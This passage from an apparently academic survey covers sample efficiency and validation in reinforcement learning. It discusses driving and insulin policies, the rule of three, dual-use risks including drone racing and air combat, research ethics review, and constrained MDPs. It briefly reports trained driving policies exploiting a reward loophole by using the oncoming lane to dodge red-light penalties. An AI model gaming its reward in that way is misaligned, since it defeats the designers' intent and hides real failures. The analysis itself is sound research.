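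Sample efficiency matters again when simulation requires a lot of computing. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a simulator that draws what a car's camera would see. It runs at about 50,000 steps per second on one GPU, compared with hundreds of thousands for simulators that use only boxes, and the network that interprets the images is also slower to train. Learning directly from images by self-play would take too much computing, so the developers used DAgger, a more sample-efficient method in which a learner acts and a teacher supplies the right action for each situation the learner gets into. On a hospital ward, more computing can't replace sample efficiency, because experience comes from treating patients.

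Expertise in training driving policies has become easier to obtain, but more slowly than simulated driving experience has. The Tartu team had public simulation software, a powerful GPU and Gigaflow's published description, but their policies scored only about 30 out of 100 on a standard set of simulated routes where Gigaflow's scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth of the size, which may account for some of the gap. Much of it came from details of the reward. For example, cars could avoid the penalty for crossing a red light by using the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues also found Gigaflow's published description of the reward at stop lines contradictory. Their policies made no meaningful progress in the test simulator until the team added random errors of up to 10% to steering and acceleration during training. A newcomer with the same GPU would also have to discover problems like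 these.

The same team watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations and 110 red-light violations to find out what had gone wrong. In their tests of traffic rules, they judged the driving by eye, which took so much work that they did it for only one of the two networks they had trained.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

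$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \log(1-p) = \log 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The table applies it to records of different sizes, all without a single failure.

| Clean record | Highest failure rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 16 patients | about 17% of patients |
| 30 runs of a robot task | about 10% of runs |
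| 149 patients | 2% of patients |
| 10 years of trading | one ruinous day every three years or so |
| 50 million miles | 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
| 300 million miles | 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles |

The patient numbers are the sizes of the two insulin trials from Shanghai. Even if the smaller trial had harmed nobody, it could not have ruled out serious harm to one patient in six. The robot example comes from 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on a company called XDOF, which repeats each of 16 tasks 30 times on real two-armed robots. Thirty repeats are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra is much better than its predecessor, with an average success rate of 41.2% against 19.6%. Showing that a robot fails at one task less than once in 10,000 attempts would take 30,000 runs without a failure. At XDOF's capacity of 480 runs a day, testing that single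 task would take two months.

Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show that a driving policy does better, a company needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. That distance depends only on the failure rate to rule out and the level of confidence, so a better learning algorithm does not reduce it.

Waymo is the only company in these sources with mileage on this scale. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts its driverless total at 271 million miles, and *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that it adds about 50 million each quarter. At that rate, a new test of 300 million miles would take a year and a half. A firm with 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 60 years.

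Even these figures are optimistic. A single fatal crash raises the requirement from 300 million miles to about 474 million. A policy that is twice as safe as the limit has only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash, so most such policies would fail the test at the first attempt. The rule also assumes that trials are independent and that nothing changes between them. Market crises come in clusters, and ten calm years are weak evidence that the eleventh will be calm. Driving software changes, and after a large update it is unclear how many of the old miles still count.

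Faster training makes that last problem worse. Waymo's whole fleet drives about 340,000 miles in the 15 hours that Cornelisse and colleagues needed to train a policy. If the fleet used all those miles to test the new policy and nobody died, the result would rule out only fatal crash rates nearly 900 times the limit or higher.

### Simulators, minor crashes and staged emergencies

Developers can test in a simulator, count events less severe than deaths, or concentrate on dangerous situations. Each method can greatly reduce the number of real miles needed if certain assumptions hold.

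At Gigaflow's prices, 300 million simulated miles would cost less than $2,500 and take about three days. But a run without failures would put an upper limit on the failure rate only inside the simulator. To apply that limit to real roads, someone would have to show that the simulator gets the frequency of fatal crashes right, and checking this directly with enough precision takes hundreds of millions of real miles. Testers could instead check parts of the simulator separately, such as how a car brakes on a wet road, but then the argument depends on their having thought of every part.

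When failures are rare, those caused by the simulator can outnumber those caused by the policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 collisions that their policy had in 44,097 scenes based on real traffic. In 97% of these collisions, either the car was already in a collision when the scene began or another simulated vehicle made one unavoidable. They judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Simulators also differ in what they count as a failure. Sisask and colleagues estimate that 84% of the red-light violations they inspected arose because the test simulator used a different definition from the one used in training. These faults made the policies look worse than they were, but the simulations also left out cameras and their errors, which probably made the policies look better.

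A simulator is much more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. One reproducible crash is enough to send a policy back for more work, and faster simulators shorten the search. Regulators can also accept a simulator for a limited purpose, as they did when they allowed UVA/Padova to be used in place of animal studies.

Counting milder events works well when they are common. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203, a gap too large to plausibly be luck. The same 50 million miles provide almost no evidence about deaths, because average human drivers would have a 61% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash.

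To estimate deaths from crash counts, an evaluator has to assume that a fixed share of crashes is severe. The results of Cornelisse and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Their policy trained by self-play alone had 213 at-fault collisions in 10,000 test scenes, and 23.3% of those collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which serious injuries become much more likely. The policy that also learned from human driving had 62 collisions, 2% of them that severe. Total collisions fell by a factor of about 3.4, while severe ones fell from about 50 to about one, so the total understated the improvement. A different change to the training could reduce minor bumps but not severe crashes, and then the total would overstate the improvement. Counting injuries is safer than counting all crashes because injuries are closer to the outcome that matters. Waymo estimates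 that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had.

Testing dangerous situations directly can reduce the amount of testing the most. In a hypothetical example, all fatal risk comes from emergencies such as a child running into the road, and a car meets one every 100,000 miles. To stay below one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the policy must fail in fewer than one emergency in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 test-track emergencies without a failure would show this, instead of 300 million miles of driving. The same idea works in simulation. When Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although some of those collisions were physically almost impossible to avoid.

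The saving depends on a complete list of emergencies and a good estimate of how often each one happens. If the list omits a situation that arises once every 50 million miles and always kills someone, the policy can pass all 3,000 tests and still cause two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, twice the limit. Robust MDPs have the same weakness when the uncertainty set omits an outcome. Ordinary driving is a slow test, but it includes situations that nobody thought to list. A sensible programme would probably use staged emergencies to reject bad policies early and ordinary driving to look for situations missing from the list.

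### Permission and liability

A good average record doesn't guarantee permission to operate. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide. This decision is compatible with Waymo's low crash rate, because freeway construction zones make up a small share of all driving and a policy can do badly there with little effect on its average. The rule of three applies to each set of conditions separately, and Waymo's total of 271 million miles may include very few in construction zones.

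Cheaper training doesn't reduce liability either. A student with one consumer GPU can now afford to train a driving policy, but could not afford to compensate even one person it seriously injured. An insurer might take on that risk for a premium, but to set the premium it would need to estimate how often the policy will injure someone. For a new driving policy, that estimate requires as many test miles as it did before training became cheaper.

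## The dual-use concern about sample efficiency

A hospital that deploys a learned policy has to pay for training, validation, permission and liability, while someone who wants to do harm can pay for training alone. In a hypothetical case where training costs $100,000 and the rest costs $5 million, a method that cuts the cost of training to a tenth saves the hospital less than 2% of its total bill but saves the attacker 90%.

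Research is *dual use* if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Almost all research on reinforcement learning fits that definition, so the label alone is not very informative. The narrower concern about sample efficiency is that letting people train policies with less experience may lead to harm that would not otherwise have happened.

### Three routes to harm

Most people think first of deliberate misuse, such as training a policy to guide a weapon or manipulate a market. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021), in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that better data efficiency and simulators would make such misuse easier for small groups. Their main example is cyberattacks, though they add that defenders could use the same methods.

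*Premature use* can happen without bad intentions. A group may have the resources to train a policy but not to check it properly, and use it anyway. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) point out in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* that developers usually test a system on the data they have, and that a smaller dataset contains fewer rare cases. Suppose one patient in 500 has a condition that makes the usual insulin dose dangerous. A developer who needs 10,000 records and sets aside a tenth for testing has a 14% chance of having no such patient in the test set. If a more efficient method needs only 1,000 records, the chance rises to 82% with the same split, yet the policy may score equally well in both tests.

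*Diffusion* can cause harm even if each developer is fairly careful, because the number of systems outgrows the capacity to review them. A regulator that can examine 20 systems a year can handle 15 applications. If cheaper training raises that to 60, applicants wait longer or each system gets a third of a full review. Whittlestone and colleagues add that developers who can train entirely in private simulators give the public fewer warning signs before a system appears.

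Premature use has the best evidence of the three. A group that could test only on its own patients would have approved seven of the eight methods in Kwon and colleagues' insulin experiment, and all seven fell short on new patients. Most of the healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed also tested only on historical data. Steier thinks the theory's main ethical risk is that people will rely on guarantees whose assumptions don't hold, for example by deploying a policy that the records barely cover.

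None of this is evidence that patients have already been harmed. Perera and colleagues find that real-world use of reinforcement learning in healthcare is still limited, so few policies could have harmed anyone yet.

### Testing the argument step by step

The dual-use argument works only if four claims are all true: sample efficiency lowers a cost, that cost was holding back a person or group, that person or group then causes harm, and no safeguard grows along with access.

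The claim that efficiency lowers a cost is secure, but the saving goes to everyone. Tucker and colleagues write a system's performance as a function *f*(*d*) of the amount of data *d*. One of their models of an efficiency gain multiplies the value of every record by some factor *a*:

$$f_{\text{efficient}}(d) = f(a \cdot d), \qquad a > 1$$

With *a* = 10, a clinic with 1,000 records can do what used to take 10,000. Tucker and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A company with 100,000 records can do what used to take a million, and they call this the *performance effect*. The clinic gains a new ability but is still behind the company.

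Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, apply the same model to computing costs. They expect the biggest spenders to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else to follow. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. At that rate, someone with 1% of a leader's budget could match the leader's present result in about three and a half years, which is how long regulators and defenders would have to prepare.

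How much a lead protects people depends on the task. In trading, where profit comes from beating rivals, Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep their advantage even when it is small. Someone who can newly afford a policy for manipulating markets would still face better-equipped firms in the main markets, though perhaps not in a thinly traded one. A lead doesn't protect people when the task has a performance ceiling, because a policy that is good enough for a harmful purpose can be used for it even if someone else has a better one.

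The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the resources needed for training were holding people back. If they had been the main obstacle in healthcare, training on existing records with few resources should have led to many systems in clinical use by now. Perera and colleagues describe other obstacles, including unclear accountability, decisions that nobody can explain and policies that work poorly in new settings. In driving, the University of Tartu team had a powerful GPU, but details of the reward still held it back. A market manipulator also needs capital and access to an exchange.

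Deepfakes are a case where the need for data really is the obstacle to misuse. They don't depend on reinforcement learning, but Tucker and colleagues use them to explain how efficiency can matter for misuse. A method that needs thousands of hours of video can be used only against people who are filmed constantly. By 2020 one system needed as few as 32 frames, so almost anyone could be a target. No similar change is evident for insulin dosing or driving, where developers need data about patients or roads in general, and much of it is already public.

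Whether new users then cause harm depends on their intentions and on the balance between attack and defence. A program that finds software vulnerabilities helps an attacker break in, but it also helps the owner fix them first. Tucker and colleagues conclude that misuse could rise or fall overall, depending on how quickly people adopt defences and whether attackers or defenders gain more from each improvement. Pilz and colleagues are more worried about fields such as biotechnology, where even a better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one designed.

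Some safeguards do extend to more developers as access widens. A hospital has to approve an insulin policy before anyone uses it on a ward, however little it cost to train, and operators need a permit to run driverless cars on some roads. These safeguards work at the point of use, so they catch careless developers much better than attackers, who don't apply for permission. Efficiency can also make oversight cheaper. Tucker and colleagues note that human feedback is an especially expensive kind of data, and that learning from fewer human judgements makes it more practical to train a system to recognise what people would reject. But cheaper training doesn't give regulators the staff they need to read applications.

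### Drone racing and air combat

Drone racing by learned controllers is one of the best-documented civil skills with an obvious military counterpart. The top speed in the first series of autonomous races, in 2016, was 0.6 metres per second. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that in April 2025 reached 100 km/h, about 46 times as fast, and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. Its controller was trained with reinforcement learning in simulation.

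The drone was not better than people at everything. The official results give no finishing time for either competitor in the final. In a separate race between four drones, the drone came third because it had no way to avoid collisions. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat another team's drone in a best-of-nine final the following January. Drones and human pilots now seem closely matched. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learned policy's best lap took 5.10 seconds and a champion-level human's took 5.19.

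The military counterpart is air combat. In 2020, a program trained by reinforcement learning won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot in a contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2023, software trained by machine learning flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, reports that six other companies will compete to write the drones' autonomy software. The contracts are evidence of demand for such software, but it need not come from reinforcement learning.

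Civil and military drone work overlap in other ways too. Lockheed Martin, a weapons manufacturer, helped run a 2019 race series with a $1 million prize, which the Delft team won. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) traces the 2025 winner's AI to one of its own laboratories, and Bahnam and colleagues say the underlying idea came from work on landing spacecraft. Klimont (2026) reports in *A2RL Season2* that the January 2026 race took place at a trade exhibition for unmanned systems. In *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, Bunker and Bunker (2026) call the 2025 win an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war.

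This is good evidence that the same kind of skill has civil and military uses, but it does little to show that sample efficiency spreads that skill. The US Air Force could have paid for training at almost any plausible price, so a cheaper method changed little for it. The evidence would be much stronger if an armed group had built a drone with a learned controller only after training became cheap, but none of these works documents such a case. Many civilians can already work on small drones, however, and cost may no longer keep many people out. *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, a Czech report by Brejlová, describes a contest in the United States that drew thousands of teams, all using the same drone with a single camera.

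### The case against the concern

Most papers on sample efficiency are far from practical use, whether beneficial or harmful. In *Turning Sand to Gold*, Fiskus and Shaham (2025) improve learning by reusing value estimates that programs normally discard. With their method, PPO scored higher in 50 of 57 Atari games and in four of five simulated robot tasks. Fiskus and Shaham hope to make reinforcement learning more accessible, but anyone applying the method to patients or weapons would still need a suitable reward, a simulator, hardware and extensive debugging.

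Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the distance between this work and its applications. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) says its work on learning efficiency is theoretical and has minimal effect on society, and Wang and colleagues give a similar reason for not discussing the impact of their theorems about KL uncertainty sets. *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also calls its work abstract, but notes that its gains apply equally to elderly care, autonomous vehicles and military uses. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (2025) goes further and names the misuse of vehicles, robots and engineered cells.

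A particular harm can rarely be traced to a single paper on sample efficiency, but hundreds of these papers together have made training much cheaper. Restricting any one paper is therefore hard to justify, and a researcher's statement that their work has "minimal impact" is little evidence about the impact of the field as a whole.

Sample efficiency also helps people with good uses and few resources. A hospital that treats 200 patients a year with a rare disease can't wait for 10,000 records. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes that researchers build on earlier trained systems rather than start from scratch, which lets them train superhuman Atari players on one GPU in a few hours instead of a few days. It acknowledges that making training more accessible could also make harmful applications easier. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), which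 covers training small models to imitate larger ones, lists cheaper models as a benefit and more effective transfer of harmful behaviour as a risk.

A program that needs fewer attempts also makes fewer mistakes while learning. Whittlestone and colleagues think this makes systems that learn in the real world significantly less risky. The benefit matters for a health app or a robot working near people, but much less for policies that learn from old records or in a simulator, because the danger there begins only when someone uses the result.

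Robustness helps a policy achieve its goal even when that goal is harmful. It still seems harder to object to than sample efficiency, since a policy that copes with unexpected conditions is usually safer than one that doesn't. The Delft drone could cope with corruption in half of its camera images. That ability would help a rescue drone fly through smoke, but it would also make interfering with the camera a less effective defence against a hostile drone. A robust trading policy that manipulated a market would similarly keep working after an exchange changed its rules slightly.

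A harmful policy would probably have weaknesses, as KataGo did, but a defender could rarely query a hostile drone as freely as attackers queried KataGo.

### Release, access and export controls

Researchers and governments can respond in several ways, and each suits some routes to harm better than others.

| Response | Harm it could reduce | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication, with code | Premature use, because outsiders can find faults | Attackers get the same code |
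| Staged release, or access only through an online service | Deliberate misuse | Fewer people can check the work |
| Disclosure of limits | Premature use | Attackers can ignore it |
| Export controls | Deliberate misuse by foreign states and companies | They don't reach methods that are already public |

Almost nobody has measured how well any of these works. Pilz and colleagues compare two forms of access through reasoning. A developer who offers a model through an online service can monitor its use and cut people off, but one who publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can't take them back. Keeping weights private is a real barrier when training costs millions of dollars, but a weak one for a driving policy that someone else can train on a consumer GPU.

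Withholding details of the method may slow imitators more. The Tartu team had Gigaflow's published description and still fell far short of its results. The team's smaller networks may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that a paper alone helps imitators less than it seems to. But withholding details also keeps outsiders from finding errors, such as the contradiction in Gigaflow's published reward.

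Leading AI companies have already become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 with its near-silence in 2023 about how it built GPT-4. They attribute the trend partly to competition and partly to fear of misuse, and say that advances now spread mostly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees changing jobs. Delaying the spread of advances is useful only if someone uses the time to build defences, so Pilz and colleagues want large developers to tell governments early about dangerous abilities.

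Disclosing a method's limits is the easiest response and the best suited to preventing premature use. Steier recommends publishing a method's assumptions and checking, before deployment, whether the data cover the situations the policy will meet. In a worked example on a small grid, 5,000 recorded episodes fail this check, but the data pass once 200 new episodes aimed at the gaps are added. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* proposes "Reward Reports", documents that set out the risks an automated decision system poses to society. Both proposals depend on developers wanting to know about problems, and neither source shows that disclosure has changed what developers do.

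Export controls are poorly suited to small policies. US rules generally exempt published research. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. Training a driving policy on one consumer GPU takes at most a millionth of that computing, so the rule would not have applied to it. Controls on drones, or on who may trade on an exchange, don't depend on how much computing was used to train the policy.

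## Ethical review of the research itself

For most papers on robust or sample-efficient learning, conference or journal reviewers are the first outsiders with any power over the work. They can ask for changes or reject a paper, but they mainly judge whether the science is sound.

### What conference reviewers can do

NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and other venues have adapted its ethics rules. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its handbook to grade each paper on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and to judge whether the authors have adequately addressed its limitations and implications. A reviewer with a serious ethical concern can flag the paper under a heading such as data privacy, discrimination, or safety and security.

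Ethics reviewers then read the flagged papers. NeurIPS (2026) asked each of them to take up to five papers, mostly during two weeks in July. They comment on risks and suggest ways to reduce them. They can't reject papers, but the conference's programme chairs can. NeurIPS describes such rejections as rare and says that in past cases it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to resubmit.

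Ethics advisers assessed few of the thousands of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2020, the first year the conference required impact statements. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that they assessed 13, all of which had strong technical reviews but had also been flagged for ethical concerns. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statement or removed problematic data.

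Even rejecting a paper doesn't keep its method from the public. NeurIPS lets authors post papers publicly before submitting them, and many do, so the method may have been available for months before an ethics reviewer reads about it.

### The code of ethics and the broader-impacts question

The NeurIPS code of ethics covers injury and death from a technology's normal use, side effects or misuse. It also covers security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and environmental damage. NeurIPS refuses research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. This rule is narrow and wouldn't exclude a learned drone-racing controller, which has an obvious military counterpart but is designed to win races.

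Authors also fill in a checklist, which they print at the end of the paper. One question is whether the paper discusses both the positive and the negative effects the work could have on society. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give a short reason. The guidance beside the question lists three kinds of harm to consider:

- harm when the technology works correctly and people use it as intended
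- harm when people use it as intended but it gives wrong results
- harm from misuse, whether intentional or not

NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, and asks their authors to mention a harmful application only if there is a direct path to it. For example, NeurIPS says that someone who improves the quality of generative models should mention that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation, but someone who invents a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

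Most sample-efficiency papers resemble the second example because their main contribution is faster learning for any purpose. The same guidance lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among possible ways to reduce harm. ICML's *Research Ethics*, the policy of another leading conference, similarly does not require a comprehensive discussion of speculative uses of general-purpose methods.

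There is a good case for this allowance. If every paper on optimisation had to list weapons, fraud and surveillance, authors would copy the list from one another and reviewers would stop reading it. However, the guidelines of TMLR, a machine-learning journal, point out that real-world impact often comes from the combined progress of many papers. If each paper leaves out harms because its own link to them is remote, no paper discusses the combined effect.

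NeurIPS's advice is not entirely consistent. A note in the handbook lists failure to discuss a method's dual-use implications as an example of a clear ethical concern, and leaves the area chair, who oversees the paper's review, to request a revision or reject the paper. An author could follow the checklist's advice about generic algorithms and still get a complaint from a reviewer who follows the note.

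The allowance is much less convincing for the second kind of harm, wrong results from intended use. A hospital that relies on a robustness theorem outside its assumptions is still trying to use it for its stated purpose, so the harm isn't remote or speculative. The people who proved the theorem also know better than anyone where it stops applying. The NeurIPS checklist has a separate question on limitations, which asks authors to state strong assumptions and consider what happens if those assumptions fail. But an author can answer it in purely mathematical terms, without mentioning who might get hurt.

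### How authors answer

Four papers illustrate the range of answers, though four papers picked by hand can't show how common each answer is.

Wang and colleagues answer "not applicable" to the checklist's question about societal impact because their paper, which proves theorems on KL uncertainty sets, is theoretical. But their introduction says that differences between training and use make reinforcement learning less suitable for "crucial domains", and a theory that helps to remove that obstacle has at least an indirect effect on society. They also answer "not applicable" when asked whether the research follows the code of ethics, because it includes no experiments. According to the checklist, that answer means the authors have not reviewed the code, though they may have misread the option.

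Nagy and colleagues also answer "not applicable" for SEAR, their sample-efficient method for training robots, because they see no immediate impact on society from improvements to algorithms. In their answer to the previous question, they mention the possible replacement of jobs as an effect SEAR shares with other reinforcement learning methods. Fiskus and Shaham see no direct path to harm from *Turning Sand to Gold*, apart from harms that better reinforcement learning programs in general could cause. Those general harms are the dual-use concern about sample efficiency, so the exception covers most of that concern.

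On broader impacts, all three answers fit NeurIPS's guidance reasonably well. Stricter enforcement of the present rules would therefore probably not produce fuller ones.

Steier, whose survey of guarantees for reinforcement learning introduces no new algorithm, wrote the most specific of the four statements. Steier names misapplied guarantees as the main risk, asks for a checklist of assumptions, and recommends *policy certificates*, which are calculated upper limits on how far a policy falls short of the best one. In Steier's example, a developer who will accept a shortfall of 0.15 can deploy a policy with a certificate of 0.12.

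Steier's other main proposal is that when the records barely cover the situations where a policy would be used, the developer should hold the policy back and publish only a range for its likely value. These suggestions are practical, but a certificate has its own assumptions, and a developer who misapplies a theorem could also misapply a certificate.

### Studies of impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required a broader-impact statement with every submission. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) gathered the statements from all of that year's papers and found that privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common themes, and that authors tended to write more about benefits than harms. One would expect this imbalance from people describing their own work, but it isn't proof of bias, since many of the methods may well do more good than harm.

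*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that authors had little official guidance on writing these statements. The guidance included advice for theoretical work with no foreseeable impact on society, so theorists could opt out from the start.

Both studies analysed what the statements said, so they can't show whether writing a statement changed a project or whether later users of the method read the statement. *AI Ethics Statements* cautions that the first year, when researchers had few examples to follow, is not enough to judge what the requirement could achieve.

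NeurIPS has since dropped the requirement for a separate section. Authors can now discuss harms anywhere in the paper, including an appendix, but discussion in the main text counts towards the nine-page limit, unlike the 2020 statements.

### Why ethics boards rarely fill the gap

Unlike ethics reviewers at a conference, the ethics boards of hospitals and universities can stop a study. In the United States, however, federal rules leave much of this research outside the boards' remit. The main rules, called the Common Rule, are in Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The US health department issued them, and 15 other agencies adopted identical text, according to the Federal Register (2022).

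The rules protect *human subjects*, meaning living people about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. A history from the National Academies Press traces this definition back to 1981. The current version adds biological samples but keeps both alternatives. Proving a theorem involves no human subjects, and research on de-identified hospital records usually involves none either, because the researchers neither interact with the patients nor know who they are. This is why Frost and Harris needed no new approval for their insulin dataset.

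A trial of an insulin policy does have human subjects, so a board must review it. Under section 46.111 of the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The board therefore examines the risk that a participant's glucose will fall too low during the trial, but not the risk that another hospital will later use the policy on very different patients.

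The limit sensibly prevents a board from blocking a study because its members dislike the laws that the findings might support. The example given in the rule is the effect of research on public policy.

SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that review boards minimise research risks to people who are not subjects. In a road test of a learned driving policy, that would include nearby pedestrians, but not those who later encounter a commercial version, because that risk comes from using the knowledge rather than from the research.

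### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Researchers at Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review to cover the risks to society that ethics boards leave out. As Bernstein, Levi and colleagues describe in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), applicants to participating grant programmes write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from several disciplines then works with them to improve the statement. Applicants get no money until they complete the process.

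The main advantage of reviewing applications rather than conference papers is that applicants can still change the data, the test population or the plan for releasing code. Once a paper is finished, its author can do little more than add a paragraph about the reviewers' concerns.

Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the review's first year, when it covered a large AI grant programme. All survey respondents were willing to submit future projects, and 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their research. The issues the panel raised most often included dual use, harm to minority groups, the range of people involved in the research and who is represented in the data.

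These results are encouraging but limited. The survey was small, and the 95% confidence interval around the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. There was no comparison group, and researchers who depend on a grant programme have a reason to avoid criticising its conditions. Researchers' feeling that the review influenced a design does not show that it prevented harm. The review covers only participating programmes, so the panel does not see the work of theorists with other funding.

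Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of requiring the review for grants from Stanford's AI institute. It also describes changes to the process since 2020 and the administrative difficulties of running it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder of basic research, had asked for public comments on research ethics. If the NSF adopted a similar requirement, ethical review would reach many theory projects years before a conference reviewer saw the results.

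### A model statement for a robustness theorem

A useful impact statement for a robustness theorem would concentrate on preventing premature use, because the authors know the limits of their result and can describe them without guessing about distant misuse. For Wang and colleagues' work on KL uncertainty sets, with insulin dosing as the example, such a statement might read:

> The theorem covers problems with a finite number of states and actions and a known reward. It assumes that the learner can sample the result of any action in any state as often as needed, and that, for every state and action, the real environment is within a KL divergence of δ from the sampled one. With δ = 0.01, an outcome's probability can rise from 5% to about 8.4%, but an outcome that is impossible in the sampled environment stays impossible. The guarantee does not cover faulty sensors for glucose, people who adapt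 to the policy, a badly chosen reward, neural networks or policies learned only from hospital records. With 1,000 states, 40 doses, a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, even the best algorithm may need about 160 million samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. We ran no experiments, so we have not tested any policy under any shift. Before using such a policy to recommend doses, a hospital would need evidence that δ covers the differences between its patients and the sampled ones, and a clinician's check that the model includes every dangerous outcome. It would then need results from silent deployment (running the policy on live data without showing staff its advice), followed by a supervised trial.

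The 160 million figure comes from the formula *SA*/((1−γ)³ε²), with *S* = 1,000, *A* = 40, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5. It is about 425 times the number of decisions in Frost and Harris's dataset. That comparison would probably mean more to a hospital than the formula.

A reviewer could check the first three paragraphs against the paper. Checking the fourth requires some knowledge of hospitals, which a theorist may not have, so it would be worth asking a clinician to read it before publication.

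## Constraints, shields and safety cases

The warnings that ethics reviewers can request in papers don't block a dangerous drug dose or a dangerous turn on the road. Engineers can act more directly by training a policy under a limit on harm, checking each action before it takes effect, or keeping a simpler controller ready to take over. They can then explain in writing why they think the whole system is safe enough.

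### A limit on average harm

A *constrained MDP* adds a second score, the cost, which counts harm separately from reward. For insulin, the cost might be the number of hours a patient's glucose spends below 70 mg/dL. The designer sets a budget *d*, and the program looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep the average cost within it:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

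Here *J*_R is the average total reward of an episode, such as one hospital stay or one drive, and *J*_C is its average total cost. A doctor can discuss a limit on hours of low glucose more easily than the number of reward points to deduct for each hour.

Many algorithms handle the limit through its *Lagrangian* form, which turns the limit into a price, λ:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right)$$

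During training, the penalty weight λ rises while the average cost is over budget and falls while it is under. Suppose the budget is 25, policy A earns a reward of 50 at a cost of 40, and policy B earns 30 at a cost of 20. With λ = 0.5, A scores 50 − 0.5 × 15 = 42.5 and B scores 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 32.5, so training moves towards A, which is over budget. λ therefore keeps rising, and once it passes 1, B scores higher.

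The limit applies only to the average. Suppose a hospital counts each hour of low glucose as 1 and a death as 500, and sets the limit at 1 per stay. A policy that kills one patient in 1,000 and is otherwise perfect averages 0.5 and passes, while one that kills nobody but gives every patient an hour and a half of mildly low glucose fails because it averages 1.5.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, propose also measuring the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. In the insulin example that average is 5, so a limit of 1 would reject the lethal policy. This average is hard to measure because a trial with 100 patients has a 90% chance of including no deaths. In a related approach, *SteinGate* (2026) limits the average of a function of the cost, and designers can choose that function to give severe episodes more weight.

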